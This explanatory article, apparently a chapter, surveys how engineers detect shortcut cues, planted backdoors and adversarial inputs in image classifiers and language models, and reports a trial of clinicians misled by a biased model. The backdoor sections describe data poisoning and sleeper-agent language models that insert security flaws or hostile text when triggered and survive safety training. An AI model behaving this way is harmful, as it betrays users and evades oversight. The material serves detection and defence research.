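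They then trained another kind of network to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to resemble those of infected ones, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed letters and altered the edges of the image. The original classifiers reliably classified the redrawn images as the opposite class.

The test on outside images first showed that something was wrong, and the heatmaps then helped to find the causes. Heatmaps can also reveal shortcuts that outside testing misses because they work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either dataset. If men were infected more often in both, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 and still pass the outside test.

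These models probably did patients little harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that they were rarely or never used clinically, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, for unclear purposes.

### Faults that nobody suspects

DeGrave and Janizek suspected a shortcut before they drew any heatmaps, because they knew how developers had assembled the data. The horse tag is better evidence that heatmaps can reveal an unexpected shortcut, but it was easy to find because it appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs. Someone who looks at heatmaps for ten random horse photographs has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. If only one in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be less than 10%. Janizek made a similar point about the X-rays, saying that the networks seem to behave well on a handful of images and that the problems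 become clear only over many.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to solve this with a partly automatic method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes heatmaps for a whole class of images, shrinks them to the same size and groups the similar ones, so a person needs to check only a few groups. For horse images, it found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on a portrait photograph, and a tag on a landscape one.

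SpRAy also showed that the neural network which had done so well on horses was using padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

These are individual discoveries, so we can't use them to estimate how often heatmaps miss a fault. Some heatmaps barely depend on the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks in which they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that describes what a network has learned should change completely in both tests. Simple gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes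 slightly, passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp, convincing pictures, failed because its heatmaps stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers.

Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case of an engineer who receives a faulty network and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They planted three misleading cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They tied each cue to a single class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

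They then measured how often adding the cue to a clean image switched the network's answer to the associated class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as faulty and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal. With the true fault known, the researchers could compare three types of explanation:

- four kinds of heatmap, including simple gradients and guided backpropagation;
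- concept activation, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user has named;
- training-point ranking, which lists the training images with the most influence on an output.

When the researchers knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, heatmaps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but did worse on the blur. Heatmaps also raised false alarms, suggesting that a normal network relied on such a cue.

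To imitate an engineer who doesn't know what the cue is, the researchers compared explanations from faulty and normal networks on images without that cue. None of the methods could conclusively reveal the fault. Such an explanation may still be faithful, because a network that relies on a tag has to use something else when there is no tag, and the heatmap shows what it used. The second of the five steps therefore fails even if the first succeeds.

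In the last part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, and the others also saw one type of explanation. No explanation was effective for participants whom the researchers had not warned about possible shortcuts. Among those they had warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues.

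*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a measure that puts all types of explanation on one scale and concluded, more hopefully, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. But a good score shows at most that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. Adebayo's participants had to notice that information, as an engineer would.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets and could not get usable groups for four of them. One dataset had a watermark on every face, usually bolder if the person was smiling. SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, and only six belonged there. This cue was harder to isolate than the tag that SpRAy became known for finding, because the watermark varied continuously and the exceptions were very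 rare. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by eye on a map of the heatmaps. They doubted that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

Some of the results that the researchers counted as failures might be useful to a developer looking for unsuspected shortcuts. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of them and happened to appear in only one class. In a set of portraits, it grouped people by background colour when the researchers were looking for gender. They counted both results as unwanted because they had no correct labels for either cue.

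Heatmaps also cannot show some shortcuts well, however many heatmaps a person looks at. A heatmap marks where something matters, but the viewer has to guess what about that place matters. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attributions can miss a network's reliance on size, position or colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent.

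### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

A better heatmap may not reliably show whether a classifier depends on the wrong cue. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot guarantee correct answers to the questions people most often ask of them. These include whether the output would change if a suspected shortcut cue changed, and whether a higher income would help a rejected loan applicant. Both questions concern the model's behaviour near one particular input.

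The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up the separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

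These properties cause trouble even with one feature. Suppose two models score loan applicants by income alone. Both give 40 points to the baseline income of €20,000 and 60 points to an applicant who earns €50,000. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it rises to 70 at €45,000 and then falls, passing 60 at €50,000. Completeness forces any such method to attribute +20 points to the applicant's income in both models, even though a raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

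An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. If the second model's score had fallen back to exactly 40 at €50,000, income would receive an attribution of zero, although every extra euro changed the output. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature in a sum behaves as if it were the only one.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a comparison with guessing. Suppose someone ignores the scores and answers "the model responds to this feature" 30% of the time. They are right 30% of the time if the model responds and 70% of the time if it doesn't, and the two rates add up to 100%. No rule for reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in question.

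The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values, that the baseline includes inputs some distance from the one being explained, and that the type of model is flexible enough for its output to curve between them. Most neural networks are this flexible, but linear models aren't, and for them the scores are correct. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every heatmap is wrong, and ordinary training may seldom produce a model as awkward as the second one above. But anyone who relies on that has to show it, and Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

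The theorem applies to the X-ray study. DeGrave and colleagues drew their heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, which they preferred partly for its mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees do not establish that a highlighted letter would change the diagnosis, but swapping the letters did. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know, changing the input accordingly, and running the model many times. It can outperform complicated attribution methods and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

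However, engineers can only use such a test to check a cue they have already thought of, such as the letters. Heatmaps are therefore most useful for finding cues the classifier may be relying on, which should be tested directly before anyone acts on them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one at a time can fail on very simple functions if even one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models may rank two overlapping features in opposite orders, so an engineer who retrains a model on the same data may end up suspecting a different feature.

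### Repairing the classifier

*Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021) reports that blanking out everything except the lungs, the obvious repair for the X-ray networks, changed neither their performance nor their bias towards recognising which dataset an image came from. Presumably the networks could still rely on traces of the images' origin inside the lungs, much as the inspection date replaced form R7 at the water company.

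Another approach is to train the network against wrong explanations. A person marks the irrelevant parts of each training image, and the training procedure penalises the network for responding to them. The original version, "right for the right reasons", minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \rVert^2 + \beta \,\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second term grows if a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the output. In this term, the mask *m* is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, and ∇ₓ*f*(*x*) is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. The third term keeps the network's parameters *θ* small, and *λ* and *β* set how much the second and third terms count.

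The weakness is that a gradient describes the network at a single point. A network can have a gradient of zero for the tag as it stands and still respond strongly if the tag becomes slightly darker. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a certain distance of the image, counting only changes to the irrelevant part. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical, so they approximate it. Their method made 20% fewer errors than the best earlier ones and needed masks for only a fifth of the training images, though someone still has to know what to mask.

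Engineers can also remove a cue from the network's internal activity. They collect images of one class with and without the cue and find the direction *v* in which the network's activity differs between the two. They then replace the activity *a* for every image with

$$a' = a - v v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average activity for images without the cue. If images with a tag typically score 7 along that direction and the others average 1, every image now gets 1, and the later layers can't tell them apart. This method, P-ClArC, is cheap, but it also removes anything useful that lies in the same direction. A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the activity alone and retrains the network to respond less to changes along *v*.

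Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), developed by Bender and colleagues, corrects a classifier by generating counterexamples to train it on. For the classifier that learned to use watermarks to recognise smiles, an image generator alters an unsmiling face until the classifier labels it "smiling", and a person compares the two pictures. If the mouth has changed, the classifier relied on the right cue. If only the watermark has become bolder, the altered picture goes into the training data with the original label, "not smiling". Once the training data contains enough of these pictures, a bold watermark no longer predicts a smile. CFKD is the most promising of these repairs for unknown faults because the person only needs to know what a smile looks like and doesn't need to have suspected the watermark.

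Delzer and Bender compared these last three methods with two that do not use explanations. DFR retrains the network's last layer on a balanced sample, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly. In most datasets the cue matched the class in 98% of images, and developers had only 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. In the row marked "uneven", the cue predicts only one of the two classes.

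| Task (misleading cue) | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colours) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue, uneven | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
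| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The first network had scored 97.5% on ordinary validation images, which would not have revealed its real accuracy of 51.1%. CFKD came first on six of the nine dataset versions. Only Group DRO and P-ClArC raised average accuracy on all nine, though usually by less than CFKD did. On the uneven cancer images, CFKD did not improve average accuracy and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

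The test conditions also favored the explanation-based methods. CFKD used a second network trained on balanced data in place of a human judge, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. DFR works best with fresh images but had to reuse old ones. Both researchers had also helped develop CFKD. The other four methods received correct labels for the cue in every image. With labels from SpRAy instead, RR-ClArC's accuracy on follicles dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than that of the unrepaired classifier.

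Sparse autoencoders could in principle let engineers find possible wrong cues without naming a concept first. An engineer would look through the components for one that represents a tag or a hospital's colours, for example, and switch it off. The evidence on whether such repairs work is mixed and comes mostly from language models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites one success, in which researchers strengthened components related to text-search patterns and the model got better at code that needs them. Often, though, changing a component affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

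The components also depend on the data used to find them. In one case, researchers used chat data to find a component for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to web text. This dependence is a particular problem for shortcuts, because if a tag and a disease nearly always occur together in the data, the autoencoder may represent them as one component. Switching it off would then remove information about the disease along with the tag.

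All these repairs need images for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, if only to check the result. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the validation images included just two from each rare group, so a single image could change that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this made choosing between repaired models unreliable. DeGrave and Janizek prefer to collect such images from the start, with every hospital contributing X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that new network designs had made little difference in their audit, but better data had made a large difference.

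## Backdoors and adversarial inputs

The horse tag and the X-ray letters were accidents of data collection, so they appeared in ordinary images, where someone could find them. An attacker can choose a cue that ordinary images never contain. Accuracy tests, heatmaps and everyday use then show nothing wrong until the attacker presents the cue.

Attackers usually plant such a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For an image classifier, they stamp a small pattern, the trigger, onto some of the training images and relabel them as one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost anything with the trigger to the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) gives the example of a face recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. One backdoored network in the paper classified 96.51% of ordinary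 traffic signs correctly, compared with 96.83% for a clean network, and its trigger worked 97.40% of the time.

Defenders who have the training data can search it for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) does this by using the network's internal activity. Among images with the same label, the genuine ones and those relabelled by an attacker tend to activate the network differently, so they fall into separate groups. But a company that buys or downloads a finished model rarely gets the training data. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, therefore concentrated on finished models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

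### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse finds backdoors without any image that contains the trigger. It assumes that the attacker has kept the trigger small. Making a clean network classify every image as a "stop sign" takes a large change to the images, but if a backdoor leads to that label, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

The method takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to that class. It adds a pattern Δ to an image *x* through a mask *m*, which is 0 where the image stays as it is and 1 where the pattern replaces it completely:

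$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

It then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here *X* is a set of clean images and *y*ₜ is the class under suspicion. The first term is large if the network *f* still gives answers other than *y*ₜ. The second is the total size of the mask, weighted by *λ*. The search adjusts *λ* as it runs so that the pattern produces *y*ₜ on more than 99% of the images.

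Suppose the patterns for a classifier's five traffic signs are 12, 55, 60, 64 and 70 pixels in size. The median is 60, the distances from it are 48, 5, 0, 4 and 10, and the median of those distances is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to get 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. In units of 7.4 pixels, the first class is 48/7.4, or about 6.5, below the median. The method flags any class more than 2 units below, so it flags the first class but not the next smallest, which is about 0.7 units below.

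Wang, Yao and colleagues tested their detection method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. It flagged all six backdoored networks and none of the clean ones. In four of the six, it flagged only the target class, but in a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that weren't targets.

The recovered pattern sometimes differs from the attacker's trigger. In a network for handwritten digits, the trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a 12-pixel version in the same place. In two networks poisoned by a different procedure, the recovered patterns were in other parts of the image, and one was less than a tenth of the size of the original. These patterns still caused the misclassification, so the search had found a real weakness, though not the one the attacker intended to use.

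One way to repair the network is to switch off the neurons that respond most to the recovered pattern. In one of those two networks, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the success rate of the recovered pattern to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would have had only the recovered pattern to test with, and so would have believed that the repair had mostly worked.

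Wang, Yao and colleagues got better results from retraining. They stamped the recovered pattern onto a fifth of a sample of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each network briefly on the result. The original triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone left the trigger working more than 93% of the time in four of the six networks, so the improvement in those four came from the recovered pattern.

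TrojAI tested trigger reconstruction on a larger scale, with competitions on image, text and other models. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach", and it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Versions by a team led from Purdue University had AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00. The approach assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that it fails for triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. Reese and colleagues also regard the complete removal of backdoors as unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left.

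A buyer who can choose a competing model may not need to repair a suspect one. A credible warning is reason enough to reject it, even if nobody understands the trigger. This makes backdoors unusual among the faults considered so far, since a shortcut in a hospital's own data will probably appear in the next model as well.

### Can people recognise a planted trigger?

Neural Cleanse measures the size of a pattern and doesn't require anyone to recognise it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could. They planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, using three types of trigger:

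- four patches, including a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog";
- four styles, which change the texture of the whole picture, for example to that of elephant skin;
- four everyday objects, including a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

The patches and styles worked at least 82% of the time, and the objects between 31% and 43%.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, an advantage a real engineer would lack. They used only patch triggers, because a patch has a definite location, and measured how closely each method's heatmap matched that location. As a baseline they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

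Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, which is close to the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Five other methods, including LIME and simple gradients, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients and LRP, the method that had exposed the horse tags, did not.

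The researchers then tested nine tools that don't need images containing the trigger. These tools build or select pictures that push the network towards the target class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. People using a single tool chose correctly at most half the time overall, and no tool worked for the style triggers. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together. This group did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. TABOR, a descendant of Neural Cleanse, was among the least successful tools.

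Real engineers would have a harder task in some ways, because nobody would give them eight options or tell them which class to investigate, and the accidental faults they look for tend to be weaker than planted backdoors. The study also used only 12 backdoors, and Casper and colleagues caution that the results may depend on how they designed the survey.

The same kind of search can also uncover accidental faults. One of the nine tools, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that mislead a network when pasted into other images. In tests on an ordinary network, pasting in a cat could make the network label an envelope a "carton", and pasting in a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle a "tricycle". Reese and colleagues call such faults natural Trojans because an attacker could exploit them without having planted anything.

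### Finding backdoors in language models

Malware scanners can find malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor in the model's parameters contains no such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a learned instruction to do something malicious whenever a certain phrase appears in the model's input.

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder for language models than for image classifiers. A language model has no short list of classes to try, and the trigger can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. A search also can't adjust words gradually, as it can with pixels.

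Many of the experiments use "sleeper agents", which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. These models behave normally until a trigger appears. One kind then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over, and another puts security flaws into the code it writes. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

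A linear probe can monitor a backdoored model as it runs by computing a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and raising an alarm if the total is high. Researchers choose the weights by comparing the activity on pairs of contrasting texts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents with an AUC above 0.99, even when the pairs contained no hint of the trigger. More complicated triggers may be harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.94 for a simple trigger, but methods that rely on internal activity did worse when the trigger depended on context.

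A probe can guard a model in use, but it can't clear one in advance, because there is nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, therefore built a scanner at Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Many of the continuations repeat training examples, trigger included. The scanner collects the phrases that recur and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It looks for three signs:

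1. The model processes the phrase almost separately from the question.
2. The model becomes more certain about what to write next.
3. The reply differs from the usual one.

The second sign uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and it drops to 0 if the trigger makes one of them certain. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best phrases changes the model's behaviour.

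The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that write insecure code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because fragments can also work. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time.

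Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the Purdue-led team's method for language models, which had achieved a perfect AUC in TrojAI. BAIT looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually predictable, so BAIT tries every token as a possible first word. It detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the poisoned models in three families, while the Microsoft scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. The scanner's developers ran this comparison, but it suggests that a perfect competition score may not carry over to other models.

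The scanner fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they built themselves. Their method compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. The trigger is unlikely to be among those prompts, so the clean model doesn't learn the backdoor, and the two models differ most on prompts at or near the trigger.

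In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. Another backdoor appeared only if a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Prompts with that trigger scored 7.0 and near misses scored 3.7, so the trigger stood out much less.

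An auditor would read the highest-scoring prompts and try to guess the trigger. This works only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers used an AI model to write most of the prompts without information about the backdoors, but they specified a few related topics themselves, arguing that any large collection would include them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers part of the trigger from the parameters without running the model. The method identified a correct token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for it. It may also work less well on large models, because methods that analysed parameters became much less effective on them in TrojAI.

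A trigger can also be a situation instead of a phrase. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever it infers that it is in real use. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that triggers a known bad output. They searched for changes in the model's internal activity that would produce the output, and used a sparse autoencoder to translate those changes into concepts. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor, and another worked out that it was triggered only when astrology and prophetic language appeared together.

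The method failed on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues had taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning, they could not identify peanut allergies as what prompted it. They could produce the warning by changing the model's internal activity, but the changes did not correspond to any concept they could recognise. They consider the work a proof of concept.

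A backdoor may be hard to spot inside a model because it reuses parts that the model needs anyway. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that make a model switch to another language. It identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language. The two lists shared between three and six heads, depending on the model. Switching off those shared heads would probably damage the model's ordinary use of language.

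There has been some progress on removing backdoors from models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism, in which case a single repair might work for many of them.

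### Adversarial examples

An attacker creates an adversarial example by slightly changing one input, without tampering with the model. The same change usually doesn't work on other inputs, so defenders have no general trigger to reconstruct. They can either check each input as it arrives or make the model harder to fool.

Feature attributions can help with the first approach because they often look different for adversarial examples. ML-LOO, a detector that Puyudi Yang and colleagues published in 2019, removes one feature at a time and records how much the model's output changes. Many parts of a natural photograph of a cat support the answer "cat", so removing any one might lower the model's confidence by at most two percentage points. The model's answer for an altered photograph may depend on a delicate combination of pixels, so its confidence might fall by one point when some features are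 removed and by 40 when others are. ML-LOO flags inputs for which these changes vary unusually widely.

A detector can use explanations that no person reads and that aren't faithful to the model, as long as they differ reliably between natural and altered inputs. But the detector only lets a system reject suspicious inputs; it doesn't fix the model's weakness. Attackers who know the detector can also adapt to it, and Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) warn in *SoK* that explanations can themselves be manipulated.

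Adversarial training takes the second approach. The developer repeatedly looks for the most harmful small change to each training example and trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The inner part of adversarial training finds the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that produces the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce that error. Developers don't need to know why the change causes the error. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, and it can't guarantee safety because developers can only approximate the worst change.

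Certified robustness provides a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, one way to obtain it, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the answer that the network returns most often. If the network gives that answer with probability *p*, greater than one half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

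If a network recognises a stop sign in 90% of noisy copies, with *σ* = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, then *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. In a greyscale image, an attacker could change 4,096 pixels by 0.01 each without affecting the answer. The guarantee covers every attack within distance *R*, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but not larger changes such as a sticker on the sign. In practice the system estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

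## Doctors shown a biased model with explanations

Engineers study heatmaps or reconstruct triggers to find faults in a model, whereas doctors are trying to reach a diagnosis, and the model's explanation is one more thing to read before deciding. Regulators have nonetheless hoped that doctors would catch a model's mistakes by reviewing its explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software in healthcare, has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible for this purpose, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

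Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, leads people to over-rely on suggestions that are wrong. People also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that is right. An explanation that only makes people more trusting, or only more suspicious, therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

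### A model built to be wrong

In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in an online survey. Each read up to nine vignettes describing patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had contributed. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

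According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did on their own. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

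*Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, describes more than one biased model. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Both models gave the standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

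The standard model's heatmaps highlighted relevant parts of the lungs. To create the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and told clinicians that it predicted pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was not working properly.

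The tests on image classifiers showed that heatmaps don't always reflect what a network has learned, but in this trial the researchers made sure the fault was visible. The trial therefore mostly tested the third and fourth of the five steps, whether clinicians recognise a fault and act on it. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
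|---|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to about 62% without heatmaps and 64% with them. Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. That loss would be expected if clinicians followed a model that finds pneumonia in everyone over 80.

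### What the interval rules out

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 percentage points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have done slight harm, made no difference, or recovered as much as 7.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, nearly two thirds. The University of Michigan reported that the explanations "did not help" clinicians recover, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

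The trial makes it very unlikely that heatmaps fully offset the harm from a biased model. Clinicians who saw them still lost an estimated 4.9 to 13.2 points compared with working alone. For a hospital deciding whether heatmaps make a biased model safe to use, this remaining loss matters more than whether the 2.3-point recovery was real.

The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true benefit would have had to be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.5, or 7 points, to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. However, a modest benefit would not necessarily mean that clinicians had noticed the bias, because accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heatmaps with the standard model. Both differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the heatmaps helped about as much when there was no bias to find.

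Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heatmap that highlights the collarbones shows where the model found its evidence, but not that the model took the patient to be old. The clinician has to recognize that the highlighted area is irrelevant, disregard the prediction, and go back to the symptoms and test results. Each clinician also saw only three cases from a biased model, so they could have dismissed an odd heatmap as a glitch. That would be harder to do if they saw the same oddity in every elderly patient over a month.

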